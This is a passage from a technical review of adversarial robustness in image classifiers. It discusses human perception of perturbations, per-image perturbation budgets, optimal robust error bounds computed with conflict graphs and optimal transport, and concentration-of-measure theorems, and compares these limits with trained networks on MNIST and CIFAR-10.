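In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a larger study with 119 people and ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and then chose one of nine animal classes. Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

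The largest perturbations in the main comparisons had an ℓ2 size of 30, ten times the usual budget for ImageNet. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over all 150,528 values in an image, changes each value by about 20/255. An ℓ2 size of 30 is still far below the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of this size doesn't affect what people see.

When the perturbations came from an attack on an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Gaziv and colleagues could also get people to report a chosen class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of that class at the same budget didn't steer people towards it.

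*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found much weaker effects with perturbations from a group of networks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255 and with unlimited viewing time, people confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the same perturbations were upside down.

In tests at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, people saw two perturbed versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. They picked the version that the networks scored higher for that class only a few percentage points more often than chance. Small perturbations can therefore influence people measurably without changing the label they would give.

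The very different results at similar budgets show that the size of a perturbation is a poor predictor of whether it changes the human label. The perturbation's direction matters more, and robust networks are better than ordinary ones for finding directions that affect what people see.

Robust networks are still an imperfect guide to what people see. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each of which made two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagree, and asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. Each of the four networks in the study agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be close to 50%, because each person's choice matched exactly one network of the pair, but a single network could have scored much higher than the others.

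Results are more informative for 17 other robust networks that weren't used to create the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more often. This gap means that attacks on robust networks probably miss some of the smallest changes that would alter a human label. It doesn't contradict the networks' robustness at 4/255, because the images weren't small perturbations of photographs.

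### A limit for some images or for all

None of these studies identifies a single budget at which labels stop being reliable, because ε*(x) varies between images. At 8/255, the class changed for only a few per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, and warn that it may be hard to set one budget for a whole dataset. Gaziv and colleagues leave open whether every photograph has a class-changing perturbation nearby, although their 90% result suggests that most do at an ℓ2 budget of 30. The best possible score for a classifier with human judgement therefore falls gradually as the budget grows.

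A possible remedy is to give each image its own budget. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. They show an image of a bird that a perturbation within 8/255 turns into a deer. This is compatible with the distances Yang and colleagues measured, because the deer isn't one of the dataset's training images.

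Balaji and colleagues first train with the same budget for every image, usually for ten passes through the data. They then attack each image with a slightly larger budget than in the previous pass. The image's budget rises if the network withstands the attack and falls if the network fails at both the larger budget and the old one.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of their larger network from 86.85% to 91.34%. Accuracy against a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 also rose, from 44.84% to 46.54%. On ImageNet, they compared the method with adversarial training at a fixed budget of 16/255. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 against PGD attacks that target a random wrong class, which are easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong class.

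| Training budget | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Set for each image | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

Per-image budgets helped at small perturbations and hurt at large ones. Some of the loss at 16/255 may come from images that no longer show their original class, where robustness would be a mistake. But the method lowers an image's budget whenever the network fails on it, whether or not people would still recognise the object. Balaji and colleagues looked at a sample and found that many images with small budgets were ambiguous, while those with large budgets kept their class at 16/255, but they didn't test this with independent labellers. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) also sets each image's budget by its vulnerability,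 so it has the same limitation.

Robust networks might help estimate which images need small budgets. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) found in *L-WISE* that a robust network's score for the correct class predicts whether people will label an animal photograph correctly. The prediction was only moderately good, at 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score could help flag difficult images, but it is far from a measurement of ε*(x).

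In theory, adapting the budget to each image removes the conflict with human labels. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) replaces the fixed budget with a region around each image that extends as far as the class boundary. A classifier can then be as accurate throughout these regions as the best possible classifier is on unmodified images. The regions can have any shape, whereas a per-image budget extends equally far in every direction, so even a budget just below ε*(x) would leave out more distant images, like x₁, that people still put in the original class.

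A benchmark with per-image budgets would also have to base those budgets on human judgments, or at least on something independent of the network being tested. Otherwise the network would face the weakest attacks on the images it finds hardest.

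## The lowest error any classifier could have on a given dataset

The optimal robust error is the lowest error under attack that any classifier could have on a given dataset at a given perturbation budget. It depends only on the images, their labels and the budget. If a trained network has a higher error, a better classifier exists but training did not find it. The optimal robust error is zero when the budget is below the separation radius r, which Yang and colleagues prove by constructing a classifier that makes no errors.

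### A perfectly robust classifier

Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, X^{(i)})}{r}$$

where X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all images of class i and dist is the distance from x to the closest of them. The classifier answers with the class whose f is smallest, which is the class of the closest image. The proof goes as follows:

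1. If an attacker moves x by a distance t, its distance to any set of images changes by at most t (the triangle inequality). Each f therefore changes by at most t/r. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, with constant 1/r. A perturbation of size r or less changes each f by at most 1.
2. An original image x of class y has f_y(x) = 0. Every image of another class j is at least 2r away, so f_j(x) is at least 2.
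3. After a perturbation of size r or less, f_y is at most 1 and f_j is at least 1. No other class has a smaller value than y, so the answer is still y.

At a budget of exactly r, f_y and f_j can tie at 1, halfway between the two closest images. At smaller budgets, f_y is always less than f_j. For CIFAR-10, where r is 27/255, f_y is at most 0.30 and f_j is at least 1.70 at the customary budget of 8/255.

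The proof takes X⁽ⁱ⁾ to be the support of class i, meaning every image of that class that could occur, and requires the supports of different classes to be at least 2r apart. The measured distances are only between images in a dataset. The theorem still applies to a dataset if one treats its images as the only ones that exist, but the classifier then has to store all of them, including the test images.

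A classifier that stores only the training images loses the guarantee. Suppose a new image is at distance a from the closest training image of its own class and at distance b from the closest one of another class. The same argument applies only if b − a is more than twice the budget. On CIFAR-10, an average image is about as close to other classes as to its own, so b − a is usually far too small, even for a budget of 8/255. Yang and colleagues note that their classifier resembles the nearest-neighbour method but matches it only when the supports are known or the data are unlimited.

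### Counting conflicts beyond the radius

Once the budget reaches r, the two closest images of different classes conflict, and any classifier must be wrong about one of them. This conflict forces only one error and doesn't affect images that are further apart, so the lowest possible error depends on all the conflicts in the dataset.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) represents a dataset as a conflict graph. Each image is a vertex, and an edge joins two images of different classes if some perturbed image is within the perturbation budget of both. With only two classes, the graph is bipartite because every edge runs from one class to the other.

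A classifier can't be robustly correct on two images joined by an edge, because it would have to give two labels to a perturbed image they share. Conversely, for any set of images with no edges between them, some classifier is robustly correct on the whole set, because it can give all perturbed versions of each image the correct label without conflict. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore the fraction of the dataset's images that are in the largest set with no edges.

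For two classes, this number is easy to compute. A matching is a set of edges that have no images in common. Every edge in a matching forces at least one error, and these errors all fall on different images, so a matching of M edges forces at least M errors. The König–Egerváry theorem states that in a bipartite graph M errors are also enough if M is the size of the largest matching: one can always remove M images and leave no conflict behind. For n images,

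$$\text{optimal robust error} = \frac{M}{n}$$

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives a more general version that also covers continuous distributions. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, moving an image of one class onto an image of the other has cost 0 if they are at most 2ε apart, and cost 1 otherwise. If the two classes are equally common and C is the lowest average cost, the optimal robust error is ½(1 − C). With k images in each class, C is 1 − M/k, and the formula again gives M divided by the total number of images, 2k.

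Pydi and Jog (2019) give a simpler proof of nearly the same result in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. At a budget of zero, their formula reduces to the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can have on unmodified images.

Bhagoji and colleagues compute the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other. They replace each distance with 0 if it is at most 2ε and with 1 if it is larger, then use a standard algorithm to find the pairing of images with the smallest total.

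### A four-image example

Take two frogs, F1 and F2, and two deer, D1 and D2, with these ℓ∞ distances between them:

| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| F2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The smallest distance is 0.20, so r is 0.10. At three different budgets, the conflicts are:

| Budget | Conflicting pairs | Largest matching | Optimal robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | none | 0 | 0% |
| 0.16 | F1–D1, F1–D2 | 1 | 25% |
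| 0.26 | F1–D1, F1–D2, F2–D1 | 2 | 50% |

At 0.16, the two conflicts force only one error because both involve F1, so a classifier that misclassifies F1 can get the other three images right. At 0.26, F1 conflicts with D2 and F2 with D1, so two errors are unavoidable and no classifier beats guessing.

If F2 were only 0.22 from D2, the smallest distance would still be 0.20 and r would still be 0.10, but the error would reach 50% at a budget of 0.11. If F2 were instead 0.90 from both deer, the error would stay at 25% until the budget reached 0.45. The separation radius determines the budget at which the error rises above zero, but the rest of the curve depends on the other distances.

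### The grey-image ceiling

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, every image can become the same grey, so each image conflicts with every image of another class. The optimal robust error is then 50% for two equally common classes and 90% for ten, whatever the dataset. The ℓ2 budget with the same effect depends on the number of values in the image. Moving every value to 0.5 takes an ℓ2 change of at most 14 for an MNIST digit and about 28 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

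The lowest possible error can stay near zero almost up to this ceiling. For classes 3 and 7 of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues calculated that it was almost always zero at ℓ∞ budgets below 0.5. The calculation keeps the original label even where people now see a different digit, so the result doesn't make robustness at such budgets desirable.

### Threes against sevens

The ℓ2 results are more informative. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes per dataset: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They compared the lowest possible error on these images with the error of adversarially trained networks under a PGD attack on the same images. Without an attack, the networks were 99.9% accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10.

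The networks' error was above the lowest possible error, and the gap grew with the perturbation budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training no longer converged at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. It failed earliest on CIFAR-10 even though that dataset had the most room for robustness, since its lowest possible error reached the level of guessing only at a much larger budget than for the other two.

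Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training fails because many perturbed images end up near the boundary between the classes. This is plausible for MNIST but much less so for CIFAR-10. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports the average ℓ2 distance from an image to its closest neighbour of any other class. In MNIST, this average is 6.3 for a 3 and 5.5 for a 7, both less than the 7.6 that attacks on two images can together cover at a budget of 3.8. In CIFAR-10, it is about 10 for a cat or a horse, while two attacks at a budget of 1.5 can together cover only 3. Few cats and horses can be in conflict at that budget, so the failure there must come mainly from the network or its training.

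### Three or more classes

Matching no longer gives the lowest possible error when there are more than two classes. Finding the largest set of images without conflicts becomes NP-hard, and that error also depends on whether the attacker can make three or more images identical at once.

Suppose images of a frog, a deer and a ship are each 6 apart in the ℓ2 norm. With a budget of at least 3, an attacker can turn any two of them into the same image. Making all three identical takes a budget of about 3.46, the radius of the smallest sphere that contains them. At budgets between 3 and 3.46, a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image can be right about at most one of the three under attack, so its error is at least 67%.

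A classifier that chooses at random between the possible labels can lower the error to 50%. If a perturbed image could have come from the frog or the deer, it answers "frog" or "deer" with equal probability, and it does the same for the other pairs. It is right half the time about each original, whatever the attacker does. From a budget of 3.46, the attacker can use one image that could have come from any of the three originals, so the lowest error rises to 67% for random classifiers too.

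In the ℓ∞ norm, the regions an attacker can reach are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If every two boxes in a group overlap, the whole group shares a point, so the intermediate case of pairwise overlap without a common point can't occur.

Dai and colleagues record these larger conflicts in a conflict hypergraph. Its hyperedges are groups of images, all of different classes, that an attacker can turn into one and the same image. Let p_v be the share of the data that image v represents, and q_v the probability that the classifier is right about v under the worst permitted attack. The highest possible robust accuracy is then the solution of a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with standard solution methods:

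$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \ge 0, \quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \ \text{for every hyperedge } e$$

The constraint holds because the classifier's probabilities for a single image add up to 1. If the attacker can make images of a frog, a deer and a ship identical, the classifier must divide that total among the three labels. Dai and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves every set of values that satisfies the constraints, so the solution is the exact optimum rather than just a bound on it. The dual of this linear program gives the attacker's best strategy.

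The number of possible hyperedges grows so fast that the full calculation soon becomes impractical. Dai and colleagues therefore also computed limits on either side of the optimum:

- If they include only pairs, or only groups of up to three or four images, they leave out some constraints. The resulting error can be too low but never too high.
- For a limit on the other side, they draw images at random and keep each one that comes up before all the images it conflicts with. The kept images never conflict, so some classifier is right on all of them. The average share of the data left out is an error that some classifier can match or beat.

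On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 4, the calculation with pairs took about three minutes and the one with groups of up to three took almost three hours. With groups of up to four, it hadn't finished after a day.

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, used optimal transport to derive an equivalent problem. They solved it with linear programming and with Sinkhorn iteration, which is faster but approximate. They also proved that leaving out large groups makes little difference if the attacker's best strategy rarely uses them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) addresses the same problem for other measures of error.

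### Trained networks and the optimum

For three-class problems, Dai and colleagues used 1,000 training images from each class. From CIFAR-10, they chose planes, birds and ships. They trained networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and its perturbed version. They then tested the networks with one of the PGD attacks in AutoAttack.

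On the CIFAR-10 images, the trained network's error was only slightly below 60% at a perturbation budget where the lowest possible error is close to zero. Guessing would give an error of 67%. A lack of training data can't explain the network's high error, because it failed on images it was trained on.

Larger networks reduced the error only at the smallest budget tested, 1. Dai and colleagues also tried leaving out the images that even the best classifier couldn't always get right, in case these were disrupting training. At a budget of 3, this raised the error from 57% to 64%.

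At the customary ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the main problem is carrying robustness over to new images. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network was about 93% accurate under PGD on CIFAR-10's training images at that budget, but only 44% accurate on its test images. At the larger ℓ2 budgets, networks fail to become robust even on the images used to train them.

With all ten classes and the full training sets, Dai and colleagues could no longer compute the lowest possible error exactly, but their upper and lower bounds on it were nearly equal up to a budget of about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is nine times the customary budget. The trained networks' error was far above both bounds, even at small budgets.

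Conflicts between more than two images had very little effect on the optimal error. CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3 had about 3 million conflicts between three images and 10 million between four, and including them didn't change the result. In the three-class problems, they mattered only when the optimal error was above 40%. García Trillos and colleagues found the same in both norms with 100 images from each of the ten classes. Pairs and triples gave nearly identical results as long as the error was below 30%. A conflict between three images changes the optimal error only if the classifier would otherwise be right about half the time on each of them, which is rare until conflicts are very common.

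The unavoidable errors are concentrated in a few pairs of classes. In MNIST, the pairs are 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. In CIFAR-10, birds and deer conflict most, followed by birds and frogs, and deer and frogs.

Dai and colleagues also looked at networks with certificates. The best one for CIFAR-10 had an error of 60% at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, and the best one for MNIST had an error of 44% at a budget of 2. Dai and colleagues give the optimum as zero in all three cases. At a budget of 2 it must be slightly higher, because the closest images of different classes conflict at budgets of about 1.2 in MNIST and 1.4 in CIFAR-10, but the difference is negligible. The comparison still makes the networks look somewhat worse than they are, because certified error includes images that are safe but lack a proof, and certification results normally come from test images, whereas the optimum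 is for the training set.

### Optima on a finite sample

All these optima apply to a fixed list of images, and a classifier can reach them by memorising the list. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks with standard architectures on the test images. The table compares these networks' accuracy under PGD with that of networks trained with the same objective but without the test images.

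| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Trained with test images | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.98% | 98.48% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 99.90% | 51.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.99% | 41.75% |

These figures are upper estimates because they come from an attack. They are still good evidence that an ordinary network can represent a nearly perfect classifier for these particular images, though they give no reason to think anyone could find one without seeing the test images.

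The lowest possible error also rises as the sample grows, because more images produce more conflicts. Dai and colleagues calculated it for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 on samples of different sizes. The full training set has about six times as many of these digits as the smaller samples.

| ℓ2 budget | 1,000 training images per class | 1,000 test images per class | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
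| 2 | 0.20% | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 21.8% | 25.9% |

The lowest possible error at a budget of 2 more than doubles with the larger sample but remains tiny. At 3.5, it rises by only about an eighth. On average, the lowest possible error on a sample is no higher than on the full distribution of images, because the best classifier for the distribution can also be used on the sample. A value near zero on a sample therefore doesn't show that a classifier could be as robust on new images.

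Pydi and Jog found that the optimal robust error for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 stays at zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, but they too doubt that this holds for the true distribution. They therefore replaced each image with copies perturbed by Gaussian noise and calculated a lower bound on the optimal robust error. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the bound was 25%, compared with zero for the original images.

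That 25% depends heavily on the amount of noise. The noise's standard deviation was half the average distance between images of the two classes. For two images at the average distance, this much noise causes an error of about 16% without any attack. The average distance must be at least 10, since an image of a cat or dog is about that far from the nearest image of another class. The standard deviation is therefore at least 5, while pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise that strong would make a photograph unrecognisable, so the bound has little bearing on real images of cats and dogs.

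The 2024 paper *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* also derives an upper bound on accuracy by spreading out the data.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes how *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* calculates an upper bound on robust accuracy. The method spreads each image's probability over its perturbation region, computes the Bayes error of the resulting distribution, and adds a term for the requirement that neighbouring points get the same answer. If the regions of different classes don't overlap, as in a small sample, spreading the probability alone creates no Bayes error. The bound then depends on how researchers estimate the distribution between the images they have.

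Even a very good estimate of the distribution may not be enough to find the optimal error, because a slight change in the distribution can change that error greatly at the same budget. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three equally common classes. If the attacker has just enough budget to move all three to the same point, the lowest possible error is 2/3. If the third class lies even slightly further away, the attacker can confuse only the other two, and the lowest error is 1/3.

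## Theorems about the full distribution of images

Several theorems go beyond a finite list of images. They assume something about the whole distribution of images, such as how widely it spreads through pixel space, and derive a limit for every possible classifier. Most rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region of more than negligible probability. If a classifier's errors form such a region, almost every correctly classified image is close to an error.

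### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial dataset whose two classes are points on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. On the inner sphere, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. This is true whichever point one picks as the north pole, so nearly all other points lie within a few multiples of 1/√n of the equator. A polar cap with 1% of the sphere's area therefore reaches almost to the equator, and most other points lie just beyond its edge.

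An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how slowly a region of given size can grow when it expands, shows that a cap is the best case. Errors of any other shape are closer to the remaining points on average. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$d = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, d is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Doubling d requires an error rate below 2 in a million.

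Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors in 20 million test points. An attack still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18.

Random testing misses such errors because few directions lead to them. A random change of a given length moves a point only about 1/√n of that length towards any particular boundary. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this on networks that each distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. About 90% of test images had an adversarial example. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes up to twice as large as the smallest successful attack, and only 0.17% of the images ever changed class.

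The sphere theorem limits only classifiers that make some errors. A classifier that checks whether a point is more or less than 1.15 from the centre makes none, and it withstands every change smaller than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network with squared activations to perfect accuracy on unlimited data. When trained on a million points, the same network had adversarial examples.

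### Images in a cube

Images with n values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, not a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar theorem for the cube. Take any classifier and any class c to which it assigns at most half of the cube. For a random image of class c, the probability that the classifier either mislabels it or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 budget of ε is at least

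$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U_c is the highest probability density of the class in the cube. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube and rises as the class is concentrated in a smaller part. For an evenly spread class and a budget of 1, the formula gives 99.97%. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, although the cube for CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of length 55.

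The result depends almost entirely on U_c. If each of the 3,072 values in a class of images is confined to 99% of its range, and the images are spread evenly within those limits, U_c is about 3 × 10¹³ and the formula gives no information at budgets below 2.1, about four times the customary 0.5. If each value is confined to half of its range, the formula gives no information below 18.4. Real classes of photographs are far more concentrated than in either example, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. If photographs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U_c is infinite.

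Nobody can measure U_c from a dataset. Even a grid that only splits each value into "dark" and "bright" has 2³⁰⁷² cells, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Some researchers estimate similar quantities from generative models, which produce artificial images, but the resulting limits apply to those images and may not hold for real ones.

Shafahi and colleagues also show that higher resolution alone doesn't make robust classification harder. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. If every classifier is vulnerable at some ℓ2 budget on the original digits, every classifier is equally vulnerable at b times that budget on the enlarged ones, and vice versa. The ℓ2 norm of the images also grows by a factor of b, so the task is as hard as before.

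Adversarially trained networks were nevertheless much less robust on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have about as many values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to a lower fundamental limit, because CIFAR-10 images vary more and their U_c is presumably smaller. They may be right, but comparing trained networks can't establish it, because Bhagoji and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10 fails at budgets where few images can be in conflict.

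### The space of all possible images

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider every image that a file of a given size can store and count each one equally, so they make no assumption about photographs. They call a class "interesting" if the classifier assigns it at least one image but no more than half of them. At most one class can contain more than half of the images, so if there are ten classes and none is empty, the theorem covers at least nine.

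For images of n by n pixels with h colour channels and b bits per value, fewer than a share r of an interesting class can withstand every ℓ2 perturbation of size

$$\sqrt{2\ln(2/r)} + \frac{2n\sqrt{h}}{2^b}$$

For an ordinary 32 by 32 colour image, n is 32, h is 3 and b is 8, so the second term is 0.43. A related formula limits robustness to changes in a small number of values, each by any amount. Together they give these limits:

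| Share of the class (r) | ℓ2 budget at which fewer images are robust | Number of changed values (of 3,072) at which fewer are robust |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.10 | 48 |
| 10% | 2.88 | 69 |
| 1% | 3.69 | 92 |

The title is stronger than these numbers justify. The formula allows every image in the class to be robust at ℓ2 budgets below 1.6, which is more than three times the customary 0.5. In the ℓ∞ norm, the theorem applies only at a budget of 1, which lets an attacker turn any image into any other. No theorem of this kind could rule out robustness at 8/255. A classifier that outputs "dark" if a single value in the image is 127 or less and "bright" otherwise is useless, but an attacker with that budget can change its output on only about 6% of all possible images.

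The ℓ2 limit need not apply to natural images either. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32 by 32 colour images, and nearly all of them look like static. A classifier has to label these as well, so almost all the images it labels "frog" look like static too. The theorem shows that most of the images in this class are near its edge, but every real photograph of a frog could be among the remaining 1%.

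Dai and Gifford also apply the result to people. They imagine a person who labels images on a screen but leaves static unlabelled. The labelled images form an interesting class, so a small perturbation can turn most of them into images the person would leave unlabelled. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings, which carry meaning while changing few pixels, and conclude that a classifier that agrees with people shouldn't be robust to every small change. This matches the evidence on human labels, but the theorem again concerns all the images a person would label, however noisy, rather than typical photographs.

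*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also uses isoperimetry, but applies it to networks instead of images. It proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The result doesn't limit what a trained network can achieve.

### Why robustness needs concentrated data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turn the argument round. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts nearly all its probability into a tiny part of the space. They scale the data to fit in a ball of radius 1 and reason as follows:

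1. Take the region where a classifier answers "frog". An image in it is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region's edge.
2. Removing a layer of thickness ε from a region in n dimensions leaves at most about e^(−nε) of its volume. This follows from the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a result about the volumes of sets.
3. If the classifier is robust on nearly all frogs, nearly all frogs must lie in what is left.

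The cube of CIFAR-10 images fits in a ball of radius 27.7. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 0.018 of that radius, so the safe part is at most about 10⁻²⁴ of the region's volume. Most of the volume in a high-dimensional region is close to its edge, so a robust classifier is possible only because the data can lie farther from the edge.

Concentration alone isn't enough for robust classification, since two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on the distance between classes. Suppose each class has a core set containing all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of those images lie within 2ε of another class's core. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This extends the separation theorem to classes that are only mostly separated.

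They also construct a case where the sphere theorems don't limit robustness. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point on the sphere, with its distance from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of the first class has no upper bound, so the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives no limit. A flat boundary between the classes is quite robust, because an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can reach it from only a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second.

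Pal and colleagues infer that photographs must be concentrated, because people classify them robustly. This is plausible at small perturbation budgets. At larger budgets, the labels people give start to change, so the inference assumes human robustness that is itself in question.

### Measuring concentration on benchmarks

Whether real images are spread out enough for these limits to matter is partly an empirical question. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) generalises the sphere result to any concentrated distribution. Let E be a region with probability of at least α, and E_ε the set of all images within ε of it. The concentration function is the smallest probability that E_ε can have:

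$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon) = \min_{E:\,\Pr(E)\ge\alpha} \Pr(E_\varepsilon)$$

Any classifier with a clean error of α has an error under attack of at least h(α, ε), where ε is the perturbation budget and h depends on the distribution of images. For a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions and an ℓ2 budget, h(α, ε) is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, a classifier with a clean error of 5% has an error of at least 26% under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 1.

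Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated h for image datasets. For the ℓ∞ norm, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the error region, and counted the held-out images within ε of that region. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched instead for a flat boundary with a share α of the images on one side and as few others as possible within ε of it. They tested both methods on artificial, normally distributed data for which the correct answer was 25.95%. Their method gave 26.37%, and the earlier method gave 89.75%.

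The table shows the highest robust accuracy that concentration would allow under each set of estimates, assuming a clean error of 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.36% | 98.65% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 94.11% | 98.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.76% | 98.25% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 90.08% | 98.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.87% | 94.72% |
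| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.34% | 94.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.87% | 93.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 71.17% | 92.66% |

Each search covers only certain shapes and may miss a better one, so the true ceiling is at least as high as the larger figure, apart from sampling error. Mahloujifar and colleagues had thought that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was close to the limit at 0.3, with an error of 10.7% against an estimated minimum of 8.3%. The later estimate suggests that this minimum was that high mostly because the search was weak. Concentration therefore explains very little of the error of trained networks, even at 16/255.

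These ceilings don't show that a classifier can reach 93% robust accuracy as it is usually defined. The calculation never uses the labels. It assumes a classifier that correctly labels every image outside the error region, including perturbed images. If a perturbation turns a frog into a deer, the correct answer in this calculation is "deer", but in the standard benchmarks it is "frog". The two definitions agree only when perturbations leave the true label unchanged, and people can check whether they do at a given budget.

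### Adding uncertain labels

The best error region in these calculations can be one that a classifier is unlikely to have. Zhang and Evans (2021) prove in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that, for two overlapping normal distributions, this region lies far from the boundary between the classes. A classifier with that error region would get the easiest examples wrong and the hardest ones right.

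They therefore considered only error regions with enough ambiguous images. They used CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's label uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 60% say "cat", the official label, and 40% say "dog", the uncertainty is 0.8. Label uncertainty averages below 0.1 over all test images, but it averaged between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks got wrong.

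With a minimum average uncertainty of 0.17 and a clean error of 8%, the estimated ceiling at 8/255 fell from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, and a later network by Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74%.

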